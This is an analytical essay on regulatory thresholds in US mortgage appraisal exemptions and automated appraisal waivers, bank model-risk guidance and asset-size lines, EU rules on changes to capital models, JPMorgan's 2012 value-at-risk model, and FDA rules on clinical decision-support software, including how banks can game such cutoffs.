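Many lenders still pay for appraisals on exempt loans. The 2019 finding that larger lenders had appraised 74% of the exempt home loans they kept covers five years of reports that only banking groups with $50 billion or more in assets had to file. It therefore leaves out small banks, which the exemption was largely meant to help. The Government Accountability Office (2021), the auditor that works for Congress, looked at a wider group and estimated that lenders obtained appraisals on about 85% of the mortgages that were eligible for an exemption in 2018 and 2019. It concluded that the exemptions had probably not increased overall risks for lenders or buyers. The appraisal rate is high partly because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally require appraisals on the mortgages they buy, whatever Title XI allows. If they relax those rules,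 the rate will fall without any change in the law.

These habits should also weaken the incentive to trim a loan to fit under the cutoff. A borrower who cuts a loan from $402,000 to $400,000 saves a fee only if the lender would accept an evaluation at the lower amount, and a lender that appraises three-quarters of its exempt loans often won't. Any bunching at the cutoff would have to come mostly from the remaining quarter. The 2019 change offers a good way to look for bunching because the cutoff rose from $250,000 to $400,000 on a single day, October 9. If borrowers or lenders had been trimming loans to avoid appraisals, the number of loans at $250,000 should have fallen after that date and the number at $400,000 should have risen. Borrowers' preference for round numbers would have been the same before and after, so it could not explain the difference.

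### Fixed and indexed cutoffs

Unlike the $400,000 cutoff, the small-loan exemption from the appraisal rule for higher-priced mortgages rises each year with consumer prices. For 2027 it will rise from $34,200 to $35,500, after a 3.9% increase in the index, according to Newsroom America's *US Regulators Raise 2027 Appraisal Exemption Threshold for Higher-Priced Mortgages to $35,500* (2026). The year before, the OCC and the other agencies announced an increase from $33,500 to $34,200, based on inflation of 2.1%. These changes attract little argument. If the $400,000 cutoff had followed the same index for those two years, it would be rising to about $424,000.

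When the agencies refused in 2019 to index the larger cutoff, they said they could consider the question in their periodic reviews of their rules. But the cutoff had not changed in 25 years, and in the most recent review they had decided against an increase, then changed their minds shortly afterwards. Inflation makes a fixed cutoff stricter every year without anyone deciding that it should be. By 2019 the $250,000 set in 1994 had lost more than 40% of its value in consumer prices, and the agencies raised the cutoff by 60% in one step. Indexing would have avoided that jump, but it would also have raised the cutoff through the 2008 crisis without requiring anyone to find that this was safe.

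Banks are now asking for another increase in the threshold. *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of March 13, 2026, directs the banking agencies to consider reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk transactions, such as small loans and refinancing where the loan is small relative to the home's value. It also directs them to consider wider use of artificial intelligence valuation tools and simpler qualifications for appraisers. The order sets no dollar figure, and because it directs the agencies to act within existing law, the Title XI test still applies.

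In an August 3 letter, the American Bankers Association and two other trade groups asked for a home appraisal threshold of $625,000, indexed every year, and a change to the $1 million threshold above which a certified appraiser is required, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). The index would follow house prices, and evaluations would remain as the fallback check, according to ICBA (2026), the community bankers' association that co-signed the letter. The proposed threshold is close to the $621,448 that the FHFA index gave in 2019, when the agencies chose to use the bottom of the housing cycle instead.

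But the V* formula ties the cutoff to appraisal fees, which have risen far less than house prices. A 2023 survey by the National Association of Realtors put the typical fee at $500, compared with the median of $450 that a commenter cited in 2019. The two surveys may not be comparable, but if they are, they support a cutoff of about $444,000.

The appraisers' organisations answered on September 1. Their letter gives the bankers' figure as $650,000, a 62.5% increase, apparently by mistake. The bankers' figure was $625,000, a 56% increase from $400,000. The error doesn't affect the appraisers' strongest argument, which is that the agencies raised the cutoff in 2019 on a forecast that losses would not follow, and should check what happened before raising it again. The agencies do not appear to have proposed a rule by early December 2026.

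### When software accepts the lender's value

Unlike the $400,000 exemption, the exemption for loans that qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac does not require an evaluation. The two companies set their own rules for checking these loans, and for most of their history they required an appraisal. According to FHFA OIG (2018), the inspector general of the companies' regulator, Fannie Mae began offering the latest version of its appraisal waiver for refinancing in December 2016 and for purchases in August 2017, and Freddie Mac started its programme in June 2017.

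*Lowering Credit Risk* (Karamon and McManus, 2024) describes how Freddie Mac's appraisal waivers work. The lender enters the loan in Freddie Mac's system with a value for the house, which is the contract price in a purchase or an estimate in a refinancing, where there is no price. The software compares this value with its own models, which use sales listings, public records and past data. If the value passes, Freddie Mac offers a waiver, and the lender may close the loan without an appraisal. When Fannie Mae's programme was new, its software relied on a database of more than 29 million past appraisals, which it searched for one of the same property less than six years old.

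A waiver also shifts risk from the lender to Freddie Mac. Normally the lender guarantees that its statements about the property's value, condition and marketability are accurate, and may have to buy the loan back if they are not. With a waiver, Freddie Mac gives up that guarantee, so lenders have a reason to want one beyond saving time.

The software considers a loan for a waiver only if its loan-to-value ratio, the loan divided by the value of the house, is at or below a cutoff. Freddie Mac at first set the cutoff at 80%. In March 2020 it began to consider refinancing without cash out at up to 90%, and refinancing with cash out at up to 70% for a main home. In October 2024 the FHFA raised the ceiling on purchase loans to as much as 97%. Appraisers' groups attacked the decision in the Appraisal Institute's *AI Letter to FHFA Regarding LTV Policy* (2024).

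Loan-to-value limits alone do not decide who gets a waiver. In Working RE's *FHFA's Massive Expansion of Appraisal Waivers*, Fannie Mae's Lyle Radke pointed out that half of the mortgages the two companies bought over a year met the limit of 80%, but only about 14% of purchases received a waiver. Radke took this as a sign that loan-to-value is not the driving factor. Every waived loan must still meet the limit, though, and a later report in Appraisal Institute (2025) on figures from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes the ratio as central to eligibility.

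Waiver use has swung widely, mostly because refinancing has. In the refinancing boom of 2020, 63% of refinancings that only changed the rate or term had a waiver, against 10% of purchases. Nearly 40% of all mortgages that Freddie Mac funded in the third quarter of that year had one. By the second quarter of 2023, when high interest rates had stopped most refinancing, the share was 8.4%. Waiver use has since recovered, reaching 28% of the two companies' loans in March 2026 (Appraisal Institute, 2026). Lenders had another reason to want waivers that autumn, when a new appraisal report format became mandatory on November 2 and threatened to shrink an ageing profession. *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) reports that some lenders were counting on waivers to avoid higher fees and delays.

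The savings reported for these programmes don't account for any value the skipped appraisals would have had. Karamon and McManus estimate that Freddie Mac's waivers saved borrowers $1.63 billion, which is 3.26 million loans multiplied by a $500 fee. Fannie Mae's figure is $3 billion, and the Appraisal Institute objects that it seems to count only the fees that borrowers did not pay.

### Resubmission and loan-to-value targets

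A lender that is refused a waiver can change the value and try again. This matters most for refinancing, where the value is an estimate that no seller has to agree to. Suppose a lender wants the highest value the software will accept for a house worth between $380,000 and $420,000. If the software returns a yes or a no each time, the lender can start in the middle, halve the range with each attempt, and find the limit to within $1,000 in six attempts. An appraiser, by contrast, gives one opinion, and the lender has to pay for a second.

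Fannie Mae's underwriting software warns lenders when an "unusually high number" of resubmissions may result from data manipulation, according to the *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). The warning covers every entry in the file, including income and debts, and is not specific to appraisal waivers. Another message appears when someone changes the property address, the occupancy or the purpose of the loan under the same file number. Neither message affects the software's recommendation. Because the warning goes to the lender, it is useful to a bank whose loan officer is cheating but much less useful if the bank itself accepts the result.

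The best-known evidence of gaming comes from the AEI Housing Center, which Cummins quotes on a blog. It reported in 2025 that waivers show more "anchoring" than human appraisals, meaning that the house's value tends to land exactly where the loan-to-value ratio reaches a round percentage with better terms. For example, a homeowner who wants to refinance $324,000 on a house worth $400,000 has a ratio of 81%. If the lender enters $405,000, the ratio is exactly 80%. That is an increase of only 1.25%, well within the error of any honest estimate. The people who estimate the value for a waiver know which value the borrower needs, which an appraiser on a refinancing usually doesn't.

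But clustering at 80% doesn't prove that anyone inflated a value. With a waiver, the borrower knows the accepted value before settling the loan amount and can borrow exactly 80% of that value. With an appraisal, the borrower learns the value later, and the planned loan rarely comes to exactly 80% of it. Even honest borrowers would therefore cluster more under waivers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing accepted values with an independent estimate to see whether they run high just at the cutoffs.

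In Working RE's *Massive Expansion of Appraisal Waivers*, the AEI's Edward Pinto reports that waiver values on refinancings were, on average, slightly below human appraisals, with Freddie Mac's values a little higher than Fannie Mae's. He considers waivers less risky for refinancing without cash out, but he opposed the higher loan-to-value limits, arguing that gaming takes a long time to discover. He told the magazine that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already collapsed into government control by the time anyone understood how lenders had gamed the system before 2008. Even if values are accurate on average, a small group of loans near a cutoff can be badly overvalued.

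### Appraisals that match the contract price

Human appraisals also have a target, the contract price. *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura, 2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, reported that about 30% of home purchase appraisals exactly equaled the contract price and fewer than 10% were below it. Independent estimates of a house's value would fall on both sides of the price and rarely match it to the dollar.

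Appraisers have a reason to match the contract price because lenders base the loan on the lower of the price and the appraised value. If a buyer agrees to pay $420,000 and expects to borrow 80%, the loan is $336,000. An appraisal of $410,000 cuts it to $328,000, and the buyer has to find another $8,000, persuade the seller to take less or walk away. Nobody in the deal wants that, and the appraiser, who normally has the contract, knows which number will prevent it. A higher appraisal would not increase the loan, so there is no reason to aim above the price.

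Karamon and McManus review studies that suggest why appraisers oblige. Appraisers who valued homes below the contract price later got less work from the same lender. Targeting was more common where more appraisers competed. In a comparison of repeat appraisals of the same homes, appraisers who knew the contract price were more likely to value the home at or above it. Rules that the companies brought in from 2009 to protect appraisers from lender pressure reduced overvaluation somewhat.

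Some of this matching is reasonable, because a price that two strangers agreed on is good evidence of what a house is worth. But most purchase appraisals still give the lender little information beyond what is in the contract. In the V* formula, this means that review catches a smaller share of bad loans than the number of completed appraisals implies, which weakens the case for a low dollar cutoff. When a purchase appraisal is waived, software checks the contract price, which an appraiser would most likely have confirmed anyway. The buyer gives up a less than one-in-ten chance of a low appraisal that would help them argue for a lower price.

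### Do waived loans default less?

Freddie Mac researchers Karamon and McManus compared 3.26 million loans that closed with a waiver between 2017 and 2023 with 2.28 million that met the waiver programme's basic requirements but had an appraisal. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind by the end of 2023. In the raw figures, 1.09% of the waived loans defaulted, against 1.66% of the others.

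Most of that gap comes from differences between the loans rather than from the waivers. The waived loans went to borrowers with better credit scores and lower debts, and 87% of them were refinancings, against 55% in the comparison group. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the waived loans would have defaulted at a rate of 1.20% without the waiver, which removed about four-fifths of the raw gap. The actual default rate was still 8.9% lower than that estimate, or 13.9% lower excluding payment pauses that lenders granted during the pandemic.

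The remaining difference may still reflect which loans the software picks. The comparison group contains loans the software turned down, many presumably because the stated value looked too high, and the software's criteria are not public. To correct for this, the researchers used whether Freddie Mac's system had a value forecast for the property when the lender made the loan. That affects whether a loan gets a waiver but should otherwise be unrelated to the borrower's risk. With this method, the estimated benefit shrank by 63%, or by 57% without the pandemic pauses. If the headline figures shrink in the same proportion, waived loans default about 3% or 6% less often. The estimate, which the researchers report in a footnote, was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original result.

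Two other factors make the waived loans look safer than they are. Their borrowers refinanced again sooner (before mid-2020, they were about twice as likely to do so as the comparison group), and borrowers can't default on a loan they have paid off. House prices also rose strongly after mid-2020, so an owner in trouble could usually sell and repay, whereas inflated values cause losses when prices fall.

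The waivers Freddie Mac granted up to 2023 do not appear to have raised defaults, which is useful evidence against the view that skipping the appraisal is reckless. It is much weaker evidence about the loans that the 2024 decision allows, because the waived purchase loans in the study went no higher than 80% of value. Suppose a buyer pays $400,000 for a house worth $380,000. An 80% loan of $320,000 would still leave the lender a margin of $60,000, but a 97% loan of $388,000 would exceed the house's value by $8,000 from the start.

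## Bank models: materiality tiers and asset size

The loan amount in a contract determines whether an appraisal is required, but no document gives a comparable figure for how important a bank's model is. American supervisors therefore suggest an asset-size threshold and let each bank decide what counts as a model, how much each model matters and how closely to check it.

### What validation checks

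A bank model applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce an estimate, such as a borrower's probability of default. Banks also use models to value securities, spot money laundering and work out how much capital they must hold against losses.

The agencies' current guidance (Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2) divides validation into three parts. Validators first examine conceptual soundness, meaning the design, data and judgements behind the model. If a default model was trained only on years of rising house prices, they should ask how it would behave in a slump. They then compare the model's estimates with actual outcomes. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default and 3.5% defaulted, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild it. Finally, they set up monitoring, because customers and markets change after the model goes into use.

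A sound model can still be dangerous if staff use it for the wrong purpose. A model built on homeowners' loans may rank homeowners accurately but renters poorly. The agencies therefore count misuse as a source of model risk and suggest further analysis whenever a bank extends a model to a new purpose. Models bought from vendors are harder to check because the vendor may keep the code and data secret.

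### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, their first joint guidance on model risk management, in April 2011. Banks were using more models, partly because of changes to the capital rules. The agencies replaced the guidance on April 17, 2026. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the two versions.

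| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to make estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software are outside |
| Asset-size line | None from the Federal Reserve or OCC; $1 billion from the FDIC in 2017 | $30 billion |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
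| Role of the board | The board or its delegate approves policies every year | Clear roles and responsibilities |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | Understand the model, monitor it and compare it with outcomes |
| Departing from the guidance | Tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was formally non-binding, but a bank had good reason to comply when its examiner spoke of expectations. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress. The OCC had already begun to loosen its approach in 2025, when it told community banks that the guidance did not require them to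 validate models every year.

The promise of no criticism has limits that vary slightly by agency. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which leaves an examiner free to cite a missing validation as part of a wider complaint. The joint text omits "alone", but a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe practices. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

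The asset threshold for banks that the FDIC supervises rose thirtyfold, from $1 billion to $30 billion. The FDIC justified the $1 billion figure in *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) by saying that smaller institutions' models are typically not complex or significant. The agencies gave no comparable evidence for $30 billion, saying only that smaller banks' own risk management usually suffices and that leaving them out fits a tailored approach. Sullivan & Cromwell infer that the figure comes from the OCC's internal organisation, because the OCC treats banks below $30 billion as community banks.

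Matching the line to the organisation chart is convenient for examiners, but the line has no clear connection with the loss a bad model could cause. A $25 billion bank that uses one model to approve $10 billion of credit card lending has more at stake in that model than a $40 billion bank has in ten small ones. The exception for smaller banks with many or complex models partly covers this case, though the agencies word the scope differently. The FDIC says the guidance "generally does not apply" to models at banks of $30 billion or less, while the OCC says it applies to all community banks, subject to its limitations.

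### Rating one model

For banks above the asset threshold, the depth of validation should follow a model's materiality, which each bank judges from the model's exposure and purpose. The agencies also ask banks to consider inherent risk, which grows with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions and weaknesses in the data. Listing and monitoring an immaterial model can be enough, while a more material one warrants "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". The agencies publish no portfolio sizes, scores or tiers, so each bank writes its own scheme.

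Suppose a bank gives each model one to three points on three factors:

| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Covers under $1 billion | $1 billion to $4 billion | Over $4 billion |
| Complexity | Short formula | Statistical model with many inputs | Machine learning |
| Use | Background information | Advises a person who decides | Decides by itself, or feeds a regulatory report |

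A model with seven or more points goes into Tier 1, and the bank validates it in full before use and again every year. A model with five or six points goes into Tier 2, and the bank validates it every three years. Any model with fewer points goes into Tier 3, and the bank only lists and monitors it.

The bank has a machine-learning model that approves small-business loans across a $4.8 billion portfolio, and the model's decision stands unless a loan officer steps in. The model scores 3 on every factor, for a total of 9, so it belongs in Tier 1.

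A manager who wants to avoid the yearly validation could fill in the same form differently. The model handles only $900 million of new loans a year, so exposure scores 1. Its method is an elaborate extension of ordinary regression, so complexity scores 2. A loan officer may overrule it, so it counts as advisory and use scores 2. None of these statements is false, but the total is now 5, which puts the model in Tier 2.

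An outsider could easily check only two of the inputs: the size of the portfolio, which is in the bank's books, and whether the model feeds a regulatory report. The bank chooses how to measure exposure, what counts as complex, when a person's power to overrule a model is real enough to make it advisory, and where to set the cutoffs. If the bank had set the top exposure cutoff at $5 billion, the $4.8 billion portfolio would have scored 2 without anyone reinterpreting the inputs.

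Splitting a model can also lower its rating. If the bank splits the model into five regional versions of $960 million each, every version scores 1 for exposure. Each version's total of 7 still puts it in Tier 1, but rating its use as advisory lowers the total to 6 and moves it to Tier 2.

Splitting a model into five regional versions can make a worthwhile validation look like a waste of money. Suppose validation costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of catching an error that would lose the bank 0.1% of the portfolio. It saves $240,000 on average across the whole $4.8 billion but only $48,000 for one region, so it appears not worth doing when each region is assessed separately. But if the five versions share a method and data, they probably share the error, and a single validation would find it in all of them. The agencies' advice to assess models in aggregate deals with this problem, provided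 that the bank's inventory records which models are related.

Banks don't publish their model inventories, so outsiders can't count how many models they under-rate. Before April 2026, supervisors could criticise a bank for a late validation, which gave the bank as a whole a reason to keep models in low tiers. The stricter requirements now come mostly from the bank's own policy, so the person most likely to under-rate a model is probably a business manager who wants to launch a product before validation is finished.

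### Tools outside the definition

The 2026 definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use, so these tools don't need a tier.

The second exclusion depends on where a rule came from. A program that refuses any loan above 4.5 times the applicant's income is outside the guidance if a lending committee picked 4.5 as a sensible limit. If analysts found 4.5 through a statistical study of past defaults, a theory underpins the design and the same code could be a model. The theory remains when a bank copies a model's results into a list of if-then rules, but an examiner who sees only the rules might not realize it. The agencies also added the word "complex" to the definition without saying how complex a method has to be, which gives banks more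 room to argue that a program isn't a model.

The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older forms of machine learning. If a bank replaces a conventional model for sorting loan files with a chatbot, the guidance no longer covers that task, even though the chatbot is harder to test. The chatbot is still subject to supervision and the bank's general risk management, but the only detailed description of a good check no longer applies to it.

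When the agencies issued the guidance, they said they would ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI. The request was still planned in July, when the consultancy Charles River Associates discussed it in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not appear to have come out by early December.

The OCC went ahead with a framework for its own examiners, announced on November 4 in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a recent executive order's term for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

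This is a better trigger than the April definition. The model guidance would exclude the simple payment agent because it is rule-based, however much damage it could do. But the framework has even less force than the guidance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework also lists reversibility among the factors a bank may weigh, which is sensible, since staff can correct a bad draft but may never recover a bad payment.

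State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella organisation has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many of those banks are far smaller than $30 billion, so the state tiers may reach institutions that the federal model guidance generally leaves alone. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators have also been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

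### Britain and Canada

Britain introduced its counterpart to SR 11-7 in 2018 and Canada in 2017, according to MathWorks, a software company. Both have since issued broader versions, and neither has followed the American retreat.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles for managing model risk, Supervisory Statement SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. This trigger is better targeted than total assets because it picks out banks whose models directly affect their safety. Banks must sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality covers size, such as the value of the exposures or the number of customers, and the model's importance to business decisions. Complexity can include how hard the model is to explain, so AI models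 tend to be placed in higher tiers.

SS1/23 also closes two of the gaps in the American approach. Someone independent of the developers should reassess a model's tier during validation, which would catch the manager who talked a score of 9 down to 5. Firms should also consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to complex rule-based tools that materially affect decisions, whether or not those tools meet the definition of a model.

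Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, issued its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated banks and insurers regardless of asset size, and the regulator expects each to act in proportion to its risks. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions give each model a risk rating based on quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio, and qualitative ones, such as complexity, the model's autonomy and its effect on customers.

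A credit model that writes its own assessments with generative AI would therefore need a risk rating in Canada and count towards a tier in the UK, but the US model guidance would not cover it. All three countries still leave the first rating to the bank.

### Splitting a change to a capital model

European Union law is stricter about banks' use of their own credit models to calculate risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans and other assets after adjusting each for risk. The capital a bank must hold is a percentage of that total, so a model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less. The supervisor must approve each model, and Delegated Regulation 529/2014 governs changes to it.

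The trigger is the percentage by which the change would reduce risk-weighted assets. The 2014 text sets these cutoffs for credit models:

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Cuts the whole banking group's risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 1.5% or more | Get approval first |
| Cuts the risk-weighted assets that the model covers by 15% or more | Get approval first |
| Cuts the risk-weighted assets that the model covers by 5% or more, but less than 15% | Notify the supervisor two months before |
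| Anything smaller | Notify afterwards, at least once a year |

The percentages count only reductions, since the supervisor is concerned about banks holding too little capital. An annex lists types of change that need approval or advance notice regardless of their effect on the numbers. The European Banking Authority has since consulted on revising the regulation.

Suppose a model covers €2 billion of risk-weighted assets at a banking group with €40 billion in total. An improvement to the model would cut that amount by 19%, or €380 million. The cut is below the threshold of 1.5% of the group total (€600 million) but above the threshold of 15% of the €2 billion (€300 million), so the bank needs approval.

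Now suppose it makes the improvement in two steps, each of which cuts the model's total by 10%. The total falls from €2 billion to €1.8 billion and then to €1.62 billion, the same 19% reduction. Each step is below 15%, so two notices would be enough. Four steps of just under 5% would cut the total by almost as much, about 18.5%, and the supervisor would learn of them only in the yearly notification.

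The regulation forbids banks from splitting one material change into several of lower materiality, and when in doubt a bank must put a change in the highest category that could apply. But it is hard to establish that two changes are really one. A bank that refreshes its data in March and revises a formula in November may have planned both together, or it may have found the second problem while working on the first. Because even the smallest changes appear in a yearly list, a supervisor can at least add up the reductions and ask why five small changes all had the same effect. Examiners get no such list under American model guidance.

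### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

The variable that triggers review can be the output of a model, so a bank can change whether it has crossed the threshold by changing the model, as JPMorgan Chase did in 2012.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank limited the portfolio's value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss that should be exceeded on only about five days in a hundred. Breaches of the limit were reported to senior managers.

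In January 2012, the office's growing position pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Managers let the traders keep the position and temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office finished a new value-at-risk model. According to the 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the new model cut the office's measured risk on January 27 from $132 million to $66 million. The bank was back within its limits although it still held the same derivatives. The traders then added to the position, which lost at least $6.2 billion.

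JPMorgan's own investigation, also published in 2013, found errors in the model, which ran through a chain of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet divided 10 by 210 and gave 4.8%. This halved every movement and made markets look much calmer than they were.

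The bank's model review unit approved this model. The investigation concluded that the reviewers had sped up their work because of the limit breach and may have been willing to overlook the model's operational flaws. SR 11-7, which called for independent and critical review, had been in force for nine months.

Managers in the office believed that the old model overstated risk, and a better model can legitimately lower an estimate. But the timing was the warning sign. The office needed a lower number, its own staff had built the model that produced one, and the reviewers knew that a delay would leave the bank over its limit. A bank could guard against this by running the old and new models side by side for several months and applying the limit to the higher figure. When JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, it restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67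 million to $129 million.

The 2026 definition would still cover this tool because the tool applied statistical theory, even though it ran in spreadsheets. But the error that halved the movements was the kind of simple arithmetic the agencies now exclude when it stands alone, and a validator who checked only the theory would have missed it.

### Staying below an asset line

A bank can control how fast its total assets grow, but it can't lower them by changing a formula, the way JPMorgan lowered its measured risk.

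The most studied threshold is the $10 billion in assets set by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Above it, a bank comes under the direct supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and loses its exemption from a cap on debit card fees. A bank takes on these costs all at once. Suppose the cap would cost a bank $8 million a year, and each extra dollar of assets earns one cent of profit a year. The bank would have to grow by $800 million to make up the loss, so it would do better to stay at $9.9 billion than to grow to $10.5 billion. A bank that crosses the threshold has reason to grow well past it, and buying another bank is the quickest way.

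Alvero, Ando and Xiao tested for this pattern in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. They found that banks bunched below the Dodd-Frank thresholds, and used the resulting distortion in the distribution of bank sizes to estimate what the regulations cost. The more profitable growth a bank gives up to stay below a threshold, the more expensive the regulation must be. The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than those banks reported. That is plausible, since banks have a reason to overstate the cost of a rule they complain about, but lose profit when they limit their growth to avoid it.

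The debit card exemption depends on assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank slightly over $10 billion in the autumn can sell loans or move deposits elsewhere in December to qualify. The consumer bureau's supervision begins only after four consecutive quarters above $10 billion. This makes a brief dip less useful to a bank that is growing steadily, though it could avoid supervision by dipping below $10 billion once a year.

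The $30 billion threshold in the model guidance is unlikely to cause similar bunching. Crossing it creates no enforceable duty, so the threshold alone gives banks no reason to limit their growth.

Congress and the agencies have recently raised several other asset thresholds. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law in July 2026 (Texas Bankers Association, *FDIC updates rules on reciprocal deposits*, 2026). It raised from $3 billion to $6 billion the size below which certain banks qualify for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12 (OCC, *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks*, 2026). A qualifying $5 billion bank will therefore have four examinations over six years instead of six. Congress set the $3 billion threshold in 2018, and consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since then, so inflation alone would justify a threshold of only about $4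 billion.

In November 2025, the FDIC raised the asset threshold for a mandatory independent audit from $500 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for an auditor's report on internal controls from $1 billion to $5 billion. It also tied future adjustments to consumer prices, normally every two years. Agencies already make yearly adjustments to the asset thresholds in the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages lending in poorer areas. The $10 billion thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act have no such adjustment. Had they followed consumer prices since 2010, they would now be about $15 billion.

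Indexing keeps banks from crossing a line through inflation alone, but the requirements still change all at once for those that do cross. Another remedy is to give those banks more time. Banks with under $10 billion in assets may replace the more complicated capital calculations with a single simple ratio. A rule from the OCC (2026) and the other agencies doubled the time that a bank can keep using the ratio after it stops meeting a condition, from two consecutive quarters to four. The rule caps this grace period at eight quarters in any five years, to stop banks from moving in and out of eligibility indefinitely. A bank that briefly exceeds the line after a surge of deposits no longer has to turn customers away before the next reporting date.

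## Medical device software: when a clinician's review replaces the regulator's

In American law, the cutoff for medical software is the definition of a medical device, which contains no number. A company can sell a program that falls outside the definition without telling the FDA. The company itself decides whether the program falls outside, by comparing its own description of the product with the definition. A bank examiner can look up a bank's total assets, but the FDA has no comparable figure for a program it has never seen.

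Congress set the current rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed some decision-support software, used to help clinicians choose tests, diagnoses and treatments, from the definition of a device. The FDA's four criteria for this exclusion come from the statute. First, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from measuring equipment. Second, it must be confined to medical information. Third, it must support or give recommendations to a health care professional. Fourth, that professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

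Congress was willing to do without the regulator because software that passes the review test lets a doctor check its advice. Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner for a 78-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, shows the guideline behind the advice and lists the facts it took from the record. A doctor who knows that the patient had a bleeding ulcer last month can see that the ulcer is missing from the list and reject the advice. If the program shows only the drug's name, the doctor can't tell whether it took the ulcer into account.

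But the test concerns what the software makes possible and what the maker intends, and doesn't require any clinician to review anything. A maker that puts a good explanation on a second screen can pass even if nobody opens that screen, so software can avoid the regulator's review on the promise of a human review that never happens. The fallback check for a small home loan at least leaves an evaluation in the bank's file, whereas the clinician's review need not leave any record.

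The FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and flag missing data. In two of the agency's examples, disclosure determines whether software counts as a device. One program ranks cancer drugs by outcomes in a database of clinical studies, and another ranks depression treatments the same way. The cancer program is not a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and points out the studies closest to the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Its maker could take it out of the device category by adding this information, which would also help doctors.

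None of the tests measures harm. Software that lists chemotherapy drugs for a confirmed cancer can pass, while software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough can't, because it analyses a signal. But the statute lets the health secretary, after notice and comment, bring exempt software back under FDA regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

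The FDA has interpreted the four tests in two rounds of nonbinding final guidance, the first in September 2022 and the current one in January 2026. Despite its title, Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces the September 2022 text.

| Issue | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Fails the recommendation test | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate |
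| Risk score | Fails the recommendation test | No general statement; several risk scores appear among the examples the FDA will leave alone |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the recommendation and review tests | Fails the review test |
| Medical information | What clinicians normally discuss | Also other information whose relevance rests on accepted sources |
| Explaining the algorithm | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

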